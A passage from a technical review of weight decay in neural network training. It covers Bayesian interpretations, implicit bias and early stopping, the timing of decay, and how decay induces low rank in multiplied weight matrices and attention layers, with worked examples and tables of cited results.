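Musat studies networks that apply the same layers in a loop and store their weights at a fixed precision. For complex functions, Musat proves that the smallest sum of squared weights needed to compute a function is proportional to the length of its shortest program divided by the logarithm of that length. At fixed precision a nonzero weight can't be arbitrarily small, so a small sum means few nonzero weights, and these store information mostly through their positions. The theorem is about the network with the smallest sum, which training may not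 find. Musat also finds that the Gaussian prior as a whole doesn't favour short programs in the same way. As networks grow, drawing their weights independently at random gives either almost no networks with small weights or almost only networks that never give any output.

### The most probable weights are not the whole posterior

Training with weight decay finds the peak of the posterior, which can represent the whole distribution poorly. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to them multiply zero in every example. The posterior for these weights is therefore the same as their prior, a bell curve of width τ, but weight decay sets them to exactly zero, the peak of that curve.

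*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compares a single network with roughly the most probable weights to a Bayesian average, which combines the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior. The average was more than five percentage points more accurate on normal CIFAR-10 test images, but on heavily pixelated images it scored 44%, against 69% for the single network. The networks in the average have random weights on inputs that never varied in training, and these weights add noise to the predictions when those inputs change. On the pixelated images, weight decay was therefore more robust than averaging over the belief it is supposed to express. The two differ most in flat directions, where changing the weights barely affects the training loss.

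This objection is weak for linear models. Their posterior is symmetric around its peak, so random deviations in the weights cancel out and the average prediction equals the prediction at the peak. MacKay also reports error bars with the most probable weights. He computes them from the curvature, so they are wide in flat directions. Neither point resolves the objection for deep networks, because their outputs are not linear in their weights.

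The peak also depends on how one writes the model. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) gives the example of a weight w with a Gaussian prior of variance 1, in a model rewritten in terms of v = 1/w. The model and the belief are the same, but the density of v, expressed in w, is proportional to w² exp(−w²/2). Before seeing any data, the most probable model therefore has w = 0 in the original version and w = ±1.41 in the rewritten one.

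Rescaling the inputs is a milder case, which can be handled by converting the prior to the new units. If τ is 2 euros per kilometre, the same belief is 0.002 euros per metre. This conversion multiplies λ by a million. The curvature h also grows by a factor of a million, so h/(h + λ) and the predictions stay the same. The delivery example had trouble with units because it used the same λ for kilometres and metres, which expresses two different beliefs.

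Weights in hidden layers have no units of measurement to convert, because a weight's effect depends on the weights around it. Hinton and van Camp, following MacKay, therefore recommend separate priors for layers whose inputs differ in scale. Normalisation layers bring a layer's output to a standard size, so multiplying the preceding weights by any positive number doesn't change the network's predictions. A belief about the size of those weights therefore implies nothing about the function that the network computes. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) recommends a separate prior strength for each normalised group of weights.

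### A prior that returns at every step

*On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them* (2020) raises the different objection that prior knowledge about the weights shouldn't depend on training length, yet the best decay does. Loshchilov and Hutter likewise found on image classifiers that longer runs need less decay. In language-model pretraining, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that λ = 0.5 mostly beat 0.1 in shorter runs but not in the longest, of 16.8 billion tokens, though the longer runs also used more data. A defender of the prior can answer that the formula describes the weights' resting values, which a short run may not reach. On that defense, the formula doesn't describe many real runs.

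Aitchison's account builds time into the Bayesian model. The best value of one weight depends on the current values of all the others, and these change throughout training, so the best value keeps moving. The optimiser's task is to track it, which statisticians call filtering. Its estimate consists of a mean μ and a variance v, and each training step has two parts:

- Between batches, the mean shrinks to (1 − δ)μ, where δ is a small fixed fraction. The variance shrinks by (1 − δ)² and then grows by a fixed amount, because the best value may have moved.
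- When a batch arrives, its gradient acts as a noisy measurement. The mean moves against the data gradient by v times its size, and the variance falls.

The first part is weight decay, which happens before the batch arrives. In their summary of the theory, Loshchilov and Hutter describe it as a small "data-independent change". Only the gradient step depends on v, not the shrinkage. When gradients are large, v is close to Adam's learning rate divided by the gradient size s, and the rule becomes AdamW, including its decoupled decay.

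If no more batches arrived, the mean would fade to zero and the variance would settle at a fixed value σ², which here is the width of the prior, not label noise. The estimate would then have lost all information from the data and returned to the Gaussian prior. Enough data can make a fixed prior negligible because it enters the calculation only once, but the drift enters at every step, so no amount of earlier data removes its effect.

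The theory explains where decay belongs in the update better than how large it should be. Aitchison's formula gives a shrinkage of δ = 0.0005 per step when the learning rate and the prior variance σ² are both 0.001, the values he uses. In his experiments, however, he treated δ as a free setting and used 0.00005, which raises the half-life of a weight that receives no gradient from about 1,400 steps to about 14,000. He assumed the drift toward zero for mathematical convenience and calls this part of the model "oversimplified", so the optimiser's success is weak evidence that the best weights drift that way.

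*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) develops the idea of forgetting without the Bayesian model. Under AdamW, too, the weights are a sum of past updates whose contributions shrink over time, effectively a moving average with a memory of about 1/(ηλ) steps. In the earlier example with a half-life of 23,000 steps, the memory is about 33,000 steps. In a million-step run, the final weights would mostly reflect the last few per cent of updates, although recent batches also reinforce whatever they have in common with older ones.

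The experiments used image classifiers trained on 80,000 to 1.28 million images, and a language model with 124 million weights trained on a quarter, a half and all of a collection of web text. The best λ was roughly inversely proportional to the size of the data set, while the best memory, measured in passes through the data, hardly changed. The Gaussian prior also predicts that λ falls as 1/N, so this result doesn't distinguish the two accounts. Wider networks needed a larger λ, but this doesn't distinguish them either, because a prior whose variance matched that of the usual starting weights, one divided by the number of inputs, would imply the same increase.

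Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that language models pretrained with larger decay gained more from later training on specific tasks. Forgetting may contribute to this gain, a benefit that a fixed prior wouldn't suggest, since a model that retains less of its old updates might adapt more easily. However, Han and colleagues link the gain to changes in the model's internal representations and to less overfitting, and either could occur without older data losing influence.

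## How does weight decay compare with the bias gradient descent already has?

Even without weight decay, gradient descent favors some settings of the weights over others that fit the training data equally well. This tendency, called implicit bias, depends on where the weights start, how long training lasts and how large the steps are. In simple models it closely resembles the effect of weight decay, so adding decay may change very little.

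### More weights than examples

A linear model with two weights and one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and target output 5, fits the example exactly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The data gradient is the error multiplied by the inputs, so every step of gradient descent is parallel to (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), the weights can only move along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and they stop at (1, 2), the shortest vector that fits. Any other solution adds a part at right angles to (1, 2), which makes the vector longer without changing the prediction.

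The argument works for any number of weights and examples. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) recall in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent from the origin always reaches the smallest-norm solution of such a least-squares problem.

Weight decay leads to the same point, (1, 2), as λ goes to 0. The curvature along (1, 2) is 1² + 2² = 5, so decay multiplies the solution by 5/(5 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the weights settle at (0.98, 1.96).

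The two methods differ when the weights start elsewhere. At (3, 1) the model already fits the example, so the data gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the weights. This starting point is the sum of (1, 2) and (2, −1), and the training example has no effect on the (2, −1) part. Weight decay halves that part every ln 2/(ηλ) steps, and the weights again end at (0.98, 1.96). For the new input (1, 0), the model outputs 3 without decay and about 1 with it.

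The part of the starting weights that fitting the data leaves unchanged can be large. With a million weights, 1,000 examples and starting weights of standard deviation 0.03, its length is about 30. Networks with hidden layers can't avoid the problem by starting at exactly zero, because the gradients on their weights would then be zero too.

### Stopping early

Stopping early keeps the weights in flat directions small, much as decay does. After t steps from zero, gradient descent has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^t of the distance to the unregularised optimum c. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare this fraction with h/(h + λ) at λ = 1/(ηt). For η = 0.1 and t = 100, the matching λ is 0.1:

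| Curvature h | Share of c after 100 steps, no decay | Share of c at rest with λ = 0.1 | λ that would give the 100-step value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.634 | 0.500 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.099 |

The last column comes from another of their results. Gradient descent that stops after t steps lands exactly on the minimum of a penalised loss, but the strength of the penalty varies with the curvature:

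penalty strength = h/((1 − ηh)^(−t) − 1).

Early stopping acts like a weight decay whose coefficient depends on the inputs. The coefficient is close to 1/(ηt) in very flat directions and almost zero in steep ones. The claim that the pull toward zero matters only in weakly supported directions fits early stopping better than weight decay, which still removes 9% of the weight at h = 1.

Ali and colleagues also prove that, for λ = 1/(ηt), the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression. As in Krogh and Hertz's formula, part of the error comes from shrinking the true weight and part from fitting noise:

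- Early stopping always shrinks the true weight less than ridge does.
- The noise part grows with the square of the share kept. Early stopping keeps at most 1.30 times as much as ridge, and 1.30² is 1.69.

Which method does better depends on where the true weights lie. If they are equally likely to point in any direction, ridge with the best λ does better, though Ali and colleagues show that early stopping at the best time has at most 1.22 times its error. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compare the methods problem by problem instead of on average. They find that gradient descent's error is always at most a constant times ridge's, while on some problems ridge's error falls much more slowly as the number of examples grows, even with the best λ. The first row of the table shows why. If the true weights are large in steep directions, ridge loses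 9% of them at h = 1 and early stopping loses 0.003%. A smaller λ would shrink these weights less but let in more noise from the flat directions.

In flat directions, t steps of gradient descent from zero already act like weight decay of strength about 1/(ηt), so adding a much smaller λ has little effect. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 100,000 steps, 1/(ηt) is 0.033, so λ = 0.1 would still matter under plain gradient descent. The condition λ > 1/(ηt) is equivalent to t > 1/(ηλ), which means the run must last longer than the time decay needs to act.

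### When the loss has no minimum

The comparison so far assumes that c exists, but in classification it often doesn't. Suppose the loss on an example is e^(−w), which is close to the usual classification loss once the model gets the example right with some confidence. A larger w always lowers this loss, so the data gradient never reaches zero and the weight grows without limit, though only roughly as the logarithm of ηt. With η = 1, a weight that starts at zero is at about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million.

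Weight decay stops this growth where λw = e^(−w), which is at w ≈ 7.2 for λ = 10⁻⁴. Between w = 0 and this point, the size of the data gradient falls from 1 to 0.0007. The curvature of the data loss also falls to 0.0007, about seven times λ, although a larger weight would still reduce the loss on every training example. The curvature at the end of training is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the data support a weight here. Low curvature may only mean that the model already fits its examples. The choice of λ also matters less than in regression, since making λ ten times smaller raises the final weight only from 7.2 to 9.3.

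With several weights, the direction of the weight vector decides which class the model picks, and its length only sets the confidence. For separable data, which a linear model can classify without errors, Soudry and colleagues proved that the weights approach log t times a fixed vector. That vector is the shortest one that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. It has the maximum margin, meaning that its boundary between the classes lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score, so after long training only the examples nearest the boundary still affect the direction.

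For example, let the loss be e^(−3w₁) + e^(−w₂), for two examples that each use one weight. The shortest vector with 3w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1 is (1/3, 1), so the ratio w₁/w₂ should approach 0.333. Soudry and colleagues also cite a result by Rosset and colleagues from 2004 that an L2 penalty leads to the same direction as λ goes to 0, although for any fixed λ above zero the direction generally differs. Gradient descent and decay compare as follows, again with λ = 1/(ηt):

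| Method | w₁ | w₂ | w₁/w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, ηt = 10⁴ | 3.80 | 9.21 | 0.413 |
| Decay at rest, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 3.06 | 7.23 | 0.424 |
| Gradient descent, ηt = 10⁸ | 6.87 | 18.42 | 0.373 |
| Decay at rest, λ = 10⁻⁸ | 5.91 | 15.67 | 0.377 |

Neither method is close to 0.333 even after a ten-thousandfold change, because the direction converges only as 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why further training can improve a classifier that already makes no errors on its training set. The two methods are also similar beyond this example. Wu and colleagues cite a general result for smooth convex losses, in which the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415 and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

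Lyu and Li's *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) extended the margin result to deep networks in which multiplying all weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the margin, measured relative to the size of the weights, keeps rising. Any direction the weights converge to satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, but in a deep network it may not give the largest possible margin.

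*Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports experiments with three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10. The weight norm, the length of the whole weight vector, rose throughout training without decay but not with it. Under moderate decay, the learning curves still followed the same pattern as without decay.

### Equal loss, equal norm, different test error

In the convex models above, the penalised loss has a single minimum, so the learning rate can't change where a long run with decay ends. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, tested this on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with large and small learning rates, then lowered the rate to 0.001 in every run after 250 passes through the data. Runs with the same λ then converged to the same training loss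 and weight norm, and so to the same penalised loss. Their test errors still differed, and only runs that had started with a large learning rate reached the lowest errors.

This is strong evidence that decay doesn't help merely by making the final weights small. Decay may still select a good solution in some other way, since two networks with equal norms can compute different functions.

D'Angelo and colleagues explain the difference by gradient noise. Each training step uses a small batch of examples, so its gradient differs randomly from the gradient on the full data set. The noise comes from the remaining errors and vanishes as the loss on every example goes to zero, which is what happens without decay, because the weights keep growing. Decay limits the weights, so the loss levels off above zero and, if the learning rate is large, the noise persists. They conjecture that training then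 behaves, on average, as if it were minimising

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + ησ²‖J‖²,

where σ is the size of the noise and ‖J‖² measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. For squared error at a perfect fit, ‖J‖² is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. So if the conjecture is right, decay does more than shrink weights according to the curvature. It also helps to lower the curvature itself.

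The table shows some of their test errors for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measured on a running average of the weights:

| Learning rate | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 33% | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 21% | 16% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 13% | 11% | 9% | 13% |

Without weight decay, a larger learning rate cuts the error from 33% to 13%. Adding decay lowers it further, to about 9%, but has no effect at the smallest learning rate. Gradient descent's implicit bias accounts for most of the improvement here, and decay helps only in combination with it.

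D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that the product ηλ controls the strength of the effect, but the table only partly supports this. Two settings with ηλ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ give fairly close errors of 16% and 13%, but two with ηλ = 10⁻⁵ give 34% and 21%. With ηλ = 10⁻⁵, decay needs about 100,000 steps to act, and these runs of 100 passes through the data were probably shorter.

In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason for the product ηλ to matter. They study networks whose output doesn't depend on the size of the weights, which is roughly true in practice of networks with normalisation layers. With η and λ fixed, training keeps moving among weight directions and visits each with a probability proportional to e^(−L/T), where L is the loss there and the "temperature" T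 is proportional to √(ηλ). Doubling λ and halving η therefore leaves T unchanged. The derivation assumes the noise is the same size everywhere, whereas in D'Angelo and colleagues' account it fades as the loss falls.

The noise account predicts that a larger learning rate leads to a smaller ‖J‖. The averaged weights fit this prediction, but the relationship reversed after D'Angelo and colleagues lowered the learning rate. They suggest that lowering the rate changes the noise and therefore the loss that training effectively minimises. But their main comparison also used runs with a lowered learning rate, so the conjecture doesn't fully explain the result that motivated it.

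### Decay changes the curvature too

Gradient descent also limits how sharply the loss can curve in any direction. Each step multiplies the distance to the resting point by 1 − η(h + λ), so if η(h + λ) exceeds 2, the weight overshoots further each time. In practice, training tends to raise the largest curvature until it stays near this limit of 2/η − λ. Decay barely changes the limit. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, it falls from 100 to 99.98. But *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* reports that the largest curvature levelled off near 80 in a fully connected network trained with these settings on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Its explanation is that decay moves the whole weight vector toward zero, which lowers the curvature in these networks. In convolutional networks, decay mainly damped the oscillations around the limit.

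By the formula h/(h + λ), decay should keep 99.98% of a weight along this direction, where the curvature h is 100, and so have almost no effect on it. But decay moved the weights in ways that reduced the curvature along this direction by a fifth. The formula assumes the curvature is fixed, whereas in a neural network it depends partly on decay.

Merullo and colleagues found a related effect in vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models. They trained them with λ between 0.05 and 0.6 on images of which a tenth had random labels. As λ rose, memorised and correctly labelled images differed more sharply in how they used steep and flat directions, with a jump at around λ = 0.3. The networks with more decay therefore stored the two kinds of example more separately, which a filter acting on fixed directions wouldn't do.

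### Does it matter when decay acts?

In linear regression, the resting point depends only on the loss function in use at the end of training. Turning decay off returns the weights to c in every direction with some curvature, and turning it on late still brings them to c × h/(h + λ), given enough steps. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, found that image classifiers behave differently. They trained ResNet-18 for 200 passes through CIFAR-10. Turning decay off after about 100 passes did not reduce test accuracy. Turning it on only after 50 passes gave a test error of 7%, compared with 5% for decay throughout, although the final penalised loss was the same. They concluded that there is an early "critical period" in which decay steers training toward a region of good solutions.

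They also applied decay during a single window of 50 passes. The size of the pull in each window wasn't the same, because it is proportional to ηλ and their learning rate fell by 3% with every pass. The last column gives the share of a full run's total pull that falls in each window:

| Passes with decay | Gain in test accuracy (percentage points) | Share of the total pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 1.92 | 78% |
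| 25 to 75 | 1.39 | 37% |
| 50 to 100 | 0.24 | 17% |

Only about 5% of the total pull remains after 100 passes, so it isn't surprising that removing decay then does no harm. Their other schedule, which cut the learning rate tenfold every 60 passes, has the same problem, and their test with a constant learning rate was inconclusive because the network didn't converge. The results of starting decay late are harder to explain this way. Their decay passed through the momentum term, which multiplies its effect by ten, so decay from pass 50 onward could still shrink an idle weight by about three quarters. The final norm doesn't explain the results either, since the network with decay from pass 50 to 100 ended with smaller weights than the one with decay from 0 to 50 and did worse.

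Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2020), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, repeated these experiments and proposed a simpler mechanism. The weight norm grows mostly at the start of training. Early decay prevents that growth, and the norm stays low for the rest of the run, while late decay takes many passes to bring it down. An update of a given size changes a network with smaller weights more, so the effective learning rate is higher. To test this, they trained networks without decay and rescaled the weights after each pass to match the norms of the networks with decay. This roughly reproduced the test accuracy of each schedule.

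They also found that the growth in the norm depends on the labels. When they shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise them, the weights moved a great deal but the norm hardly grew. Weight decay therefore counteracts growth that depends on the data, even though the decay rule itself does not.

Golatkar and colleagues accept that decay raises the effective learning rate but argue that this helps only early in training. Their results held without normalisation layers, so the benefit isn't limited to networks that are insensitive to the size of their weights. They also found that decay raised a measure of total curvature early in training. The peak of this measure had a correlation of 0.92 with test accuracy, while the correlation for its final value was only 0.29. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* reports lower curvature with decay, but it measures curvature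 only in the steepest direction, so both findings can be true.

*Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of the falling learning rate by training language models at a constant rate. It applied the same decay for a tenth of training, either at the start or from the 60% mark. The early decay improved the final loss and the late decay worsened it, so timing matters even when the total pull is equal. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, decay during the first 44% of training left the model clearly worse than one without decay when the decay stopped, and it overtook that model only after 73% of training.

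However, weight decay sometimes works better when it starts later in training. In the small transformers of *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), applying decay only during the first quarter of training gave about 15% accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, the same as no decay. Applying it for an equally long window that began between 12.5% and 62.5% of the way through training gave 91%, the same as constant decay.

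## What changes when weights are multiplied together in layers?

The fraction h/(h + λ) describes a weight that multiplies an input directly. In a network with several layers, a signal passes through one weight after another, so the data constrain products of weights. Weight decay still pulls on each weight in the same way, but the fraction no longer describes where the product settles. A product that the data support only weakly goes all the way to zero, and with three or more factors even a well-supported product can end at zero.

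### Two weights in place of one

Suppose a model multiplies its input by u and then by v. Its predictions depend only on the product p = uv, so the data loss is still a bowl with curvature h and its lowest point at c, which we take to be positive. With an L2 penalty on both weights, the total is

½h(uv − c)² + (λ/2)(u² + v²).

At a resting point, the slopes with respect to u and v are both zero:

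hv(uv − c) + λu = 0 and hu(uv − c) + λv = 0.

Multiplying the left equation by u and the right one by v, then subtracting, gives λ(u² − v²) = 0, so the two weights have the same size. If they aren't zero, they also have the same sign, and dividing by u leaves h(p − c) + λ = 0, or

p = c − λ/h.

This solution exists only if hc is larger than λ. Otherwise the only resting point is u = v = 0. With λ = 0.1 and c = 1:

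| Curvature h | Single weight at rest | Product of two weights at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0 |

Under decay, a product keeps a fraction 1 − λ/(hc) of c, so the fraction now depends on c as well as h. In the earlier example, the flat direction has h = 0.01 and c = 100, and the steep one has h = 10 and c = 0.1. A single weight keeps 9% of c in the flat direction and 99% in the steep one, but a product keeps 90% in each because hc = 1 for both.

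The quantity hc is the size of the data gradient on the product when the product is zero. In linear regression, it is the average of input times label, which is their covariance if the inputs have mean zero. The textbook statement that decay shrinks the weights on inputs with low covariance with the target is therefore right for a product of two weights, though it is wrong for a single weight. In the hospital example, hc for the rare medical condition is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. A single weight kept about 1% of the condition's 20-day effect, but a product would keep none of it.

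### Why the product goes to zero

Different pairs of weights can have the same product. For example, 1 × 1, 2 × 0.5 and 10 × 0.1 all equal 1, but their sums of squares are 2, 4.25 and about 100. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) represents the pairs with a given product as a hyperbola, whose points nearest the origin have factors of equal size. If the penalty on weights u and v is (λ/2)(u² + v²), its smallest value for a given product is λ|uv|, because u² + v² is never less than 2|uv|. This is an L1 penalty on the product, which can hold the product at zero.

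It may seem odd that multiplying each weight by (1 − ηλ) can act like a pull of constant size. If the two weights are equal and the steps are small, one step changes the product by about

−2ηp × [h(p − c) + λ].

When two weights u and v are multiplied together, decay still removes a fixed fraction of their product, 2ηλ per step. But the data gradient on u is multiplied by v, and the gradient on v by u, so as the product shrinks, the push from the data weakens at the same rate as the decay. If λ is larger than hc, decay is therefore stronger at every size, and the product keeps shrinking toward zero. With a single weight, the push from the data stays near hc as the weight approaches zero, so it always stops the decline before zero.

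The product gets arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it. In the flat direction with h = 0.01, a product that starts at 1 falls to 0.82 after 100 steps with η = 0.01, and to 0.0001 after 5,000. A single weight falls to 0.905 after 100 steps and 0.095 after 5,000.

### From two weights to two matrices

A layer's weights form a matrix, which stretches its inputs by different factors along perpendicular directions. These factors are the matrix's singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is its rank. If a network multiplies by two matrices in succession, the smallest L2 penalty for a given product is λ times the sum of the product's singular values. Penalising this sum, called the nuclear norm, acts like an L1 penalty on the singular values, so it removes the small ones and lowers the rank.

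*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that for any differentiable loss, an L2 penalty on two matrices that are multiplied together gives the same local minima as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. It also shows that, if the weights stay bounded, the gap between the two penalties closes exponentially during training with very small steps. With just two weights, u and v, this happens because the data terms cancel in the change of u² − v², so decay shrinks this difference by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step, whatever the data are. The bias toward low rank can therefore start long before training converges.

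Suppose a target matrix has singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the curvature is 1 in every direction, and λ = 0.5. If the model is a product of two matrices, the product's singular values settle at 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the rank drops from five to three. If the model is a single matrix, they settle at 0.13, 0.27, 0.40, 0.53 and 0.67, and the rank stays at five. Kobayashi and colleagues observed the same thresholding when they trained two 5-by-5 matrices on a target with these singular values. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) also proves the equivalence for two-layer linear networks and shows that the rank of the learned representation collapses as decay increases.

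Most networks have a nonlinear function between their weight matrices, so this result doesn't apply to them directly. But ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Halving all the weights into a ReLU unit and doubling all the weights out of it therefore doesn't change the network's output. Among such rescalings, the smallest penalty for the unit is λ times the length of its incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one, so decay can drive all of a unit's weights to zero.

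### Three or more factors

Near u = v = 0, the two-weight loss is approximately a constant plus

(λ/2)(u² + v²) − hcuv.

At the origin, the curvature of the loss is λ − hc along the line u = v and λ + hc along the line u = −v. If hc is larger than λ, the loss falls along the first line and rises along the second, so the origin is a saddle. Training then moves away from the origin from almost any starting point, however small the initial weights are.

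With three weights u, v and w, the data term near the origin is −hcuvw. When all three weights are small, this term is much smaller than the squared terms in the penalty. For example, when u = v = w = 0.01, hc = 1 and λ = 0.1, the data term lowers the loss by 0.000001 and the penalty raises it by 0.000015. The origin is therefore a local minimum, however strongly the data support a nonzero product. *Deep Weight Factorization* expresses this as a penalty on the product p. With D equal factors, the penalty is proportional to |p|^(2/D), and for D = 3 its slope grows without limit as p approaches zero.

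Suppose h = 1, c = 1 and λ = 0.1, and the three weights start out equal. If they start above about 0.1, they settle at 0.964, where their product is 0.896 and the penalised loss is 0.145. If they start below that, they shrink to zero, where the loss is 0.5. With h = 10, the boundary between these outcomes moves down to 0.01. So decay can remove a direction that the data strongly support if its weights start below the boundary or fall below it during training.

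*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) analyzes linear networks with a single output and weight decay. With one hidden layer, where two layers of weights are multiplied together, it proves that setting all weights to zero gives either a saddle point or the best solution overall. With two or more hidden layers, zero is always a local minimum. When that minimum is not the best solution, weight decay is the cause, because *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) proves that without a penalty, every local minimum of a deep linear network with squared error is a global one, given mild conditions on the data.

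Starting weights usually have a size of about one divided by the square root of the layer's width, whatever the task, but the size of the region around zero that traps them depends on the task. Ziyin and colleagues trained nonlinear networks with two hidden layers of 32 units on tasks in which the input carried little information about the label. The networks got stuck at zero, while linear regression did not. They also increased decay in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 until it did no better than a model that ignores its input, which never happened to a linear model. But strong enough decay also makes zero the best solution, so these collapses don't prove that small starting weights caused them.

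In deeper networks, decay also tends to equalise the sum of squared weights across layers. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, these sums are equal once the weights stop changing. In deep linear networks that meet an alignment condition, every weight matrix except the last has rank one.

### Attention layers in language models

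Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each token draw information from other tokens. These layers contain two pairs of matrices, and the matrices in each pair are multiplied together with no nonlinear function between them. The query and key matrices determine which tokens draw on which, and the value and output matrices determine what information they receive. The nuclear-norm argument applies to both pairs, apart from the complications of Adam.

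Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on transformers with 125 million weights, trained on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They varied λ separately in the attention layers and in the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. More decay in the attention layers clearly lowered the rank of both products, which they measured as the share of singular values needed to make up 95% of their sum. The table shows perplexity on new text, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better:

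| λ in feed-forward layers | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Setting λ = 0.1 in the attention layers improved perplexity by less than 1%, and raising λ to 0.25 erased some or all of that gain. Decay in the feed-forward layers improved perplexity by 3% to 4%. A little rank reduction may therefore help, but it accounts for a small part of the benefit of decay in these models.

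In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, Kobayashi and colleagues found the query and key matrices nearly balanced, as the theory predicts. Balance means the L2 penalty equals the nuclear-norm penalty, but it doesn't show that λ was large enough to remove any singular values. In newer and larger models, the usual λ = 0.1 may be too small to do so. Han and colleagues found that it left the attention products of a billion-weight OLMo-2 model at nearly full rank. Raising λ to 1 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product and hardly changed the value-output product. In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-output product stayed about the same up to λ = 1. Above that, both the rank and the models' performance collapsed.

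In Han and colleagues' OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per weight, stronger decay raised the loss on new text from 2.609 at λ = 0.1 to 2.621 at λ = 0.3 and 2.706 at λ = 1. The gain from later training more than made up for this. On reasoning tasks, λ = 0.3 then did best, and λ = 1 still beat λ = 0.1. They conjecture that lower rank contributes to the gain by keeping a model from fitting noise in its pretraining data, but their experiments can't separate this from the other effects of decay.

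### Low rank in other layers

Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), reports training an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a small language model with increasing λ, up to 0.1 for the image classifier and 10 for the others. More decay lowered the effective rank of the weight matrices in all four networks, meaning that fewer singular values made up most of the total. Moderate decay sometimes improved performance, and some networks still worked with much more decay and far lower rank. Beyond a point that differed between networks, the weights shrank toward zero and performance collapsed.

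The nuclear-norm argument only partly explains these results. It requires neighbouring matrices to share their singular directions, and Yunis found little such alignment, except in the language model with the strongest decay. Yunis's explanation is that the largest singular values matter most for the loss, so shrinking the small ones reduces the penalty with little effect on the loss. This is close to the original argument about weakly supported directions. Yunis also suggests that language models may need a higher rank than image classifiers because they have to memorise rare words.

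Ordinary decay multiplies every singular value of a matrix by the same factor, so it doesn't favour low rank unless the data gradient changes the singular values differently. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) instead subtracts roughly the same amount from each singular value, which directly penalises the nuclear norm of each matrix. In a language model with 257 million weights, this cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the loss on new text by 1.10%, compared with no decay.

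They then compressed models with 500 million weights by deleting small singular values, allowing the loss to rise by up to 4%. The model trained with the new penalty shrank by a factor of 1.89, compared with 1.14 for the one trained with ordinary decay. Ordinary decay therefore left the matrices much further from low rank. The new penalty also limited memorisation. When 60% of the labels in a small set of handwritten digits were random, accuracy on new digits was up to 17.8 percentage points higher with the new penalty than with ordinary decay.

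However, small singular values can be important even when a few large ones dominate. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) examines networks that had learned algorithms, keeping only the largest singular components of the change training made to each matrix. Keeping 50 components preserved about 88% of the sum of squared changes but left the networks performing at chance. Performance began to recover only with 80 to 100 components. Stronger decay made this worse by moving essential information further into the small components.

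### Learning to copy the input

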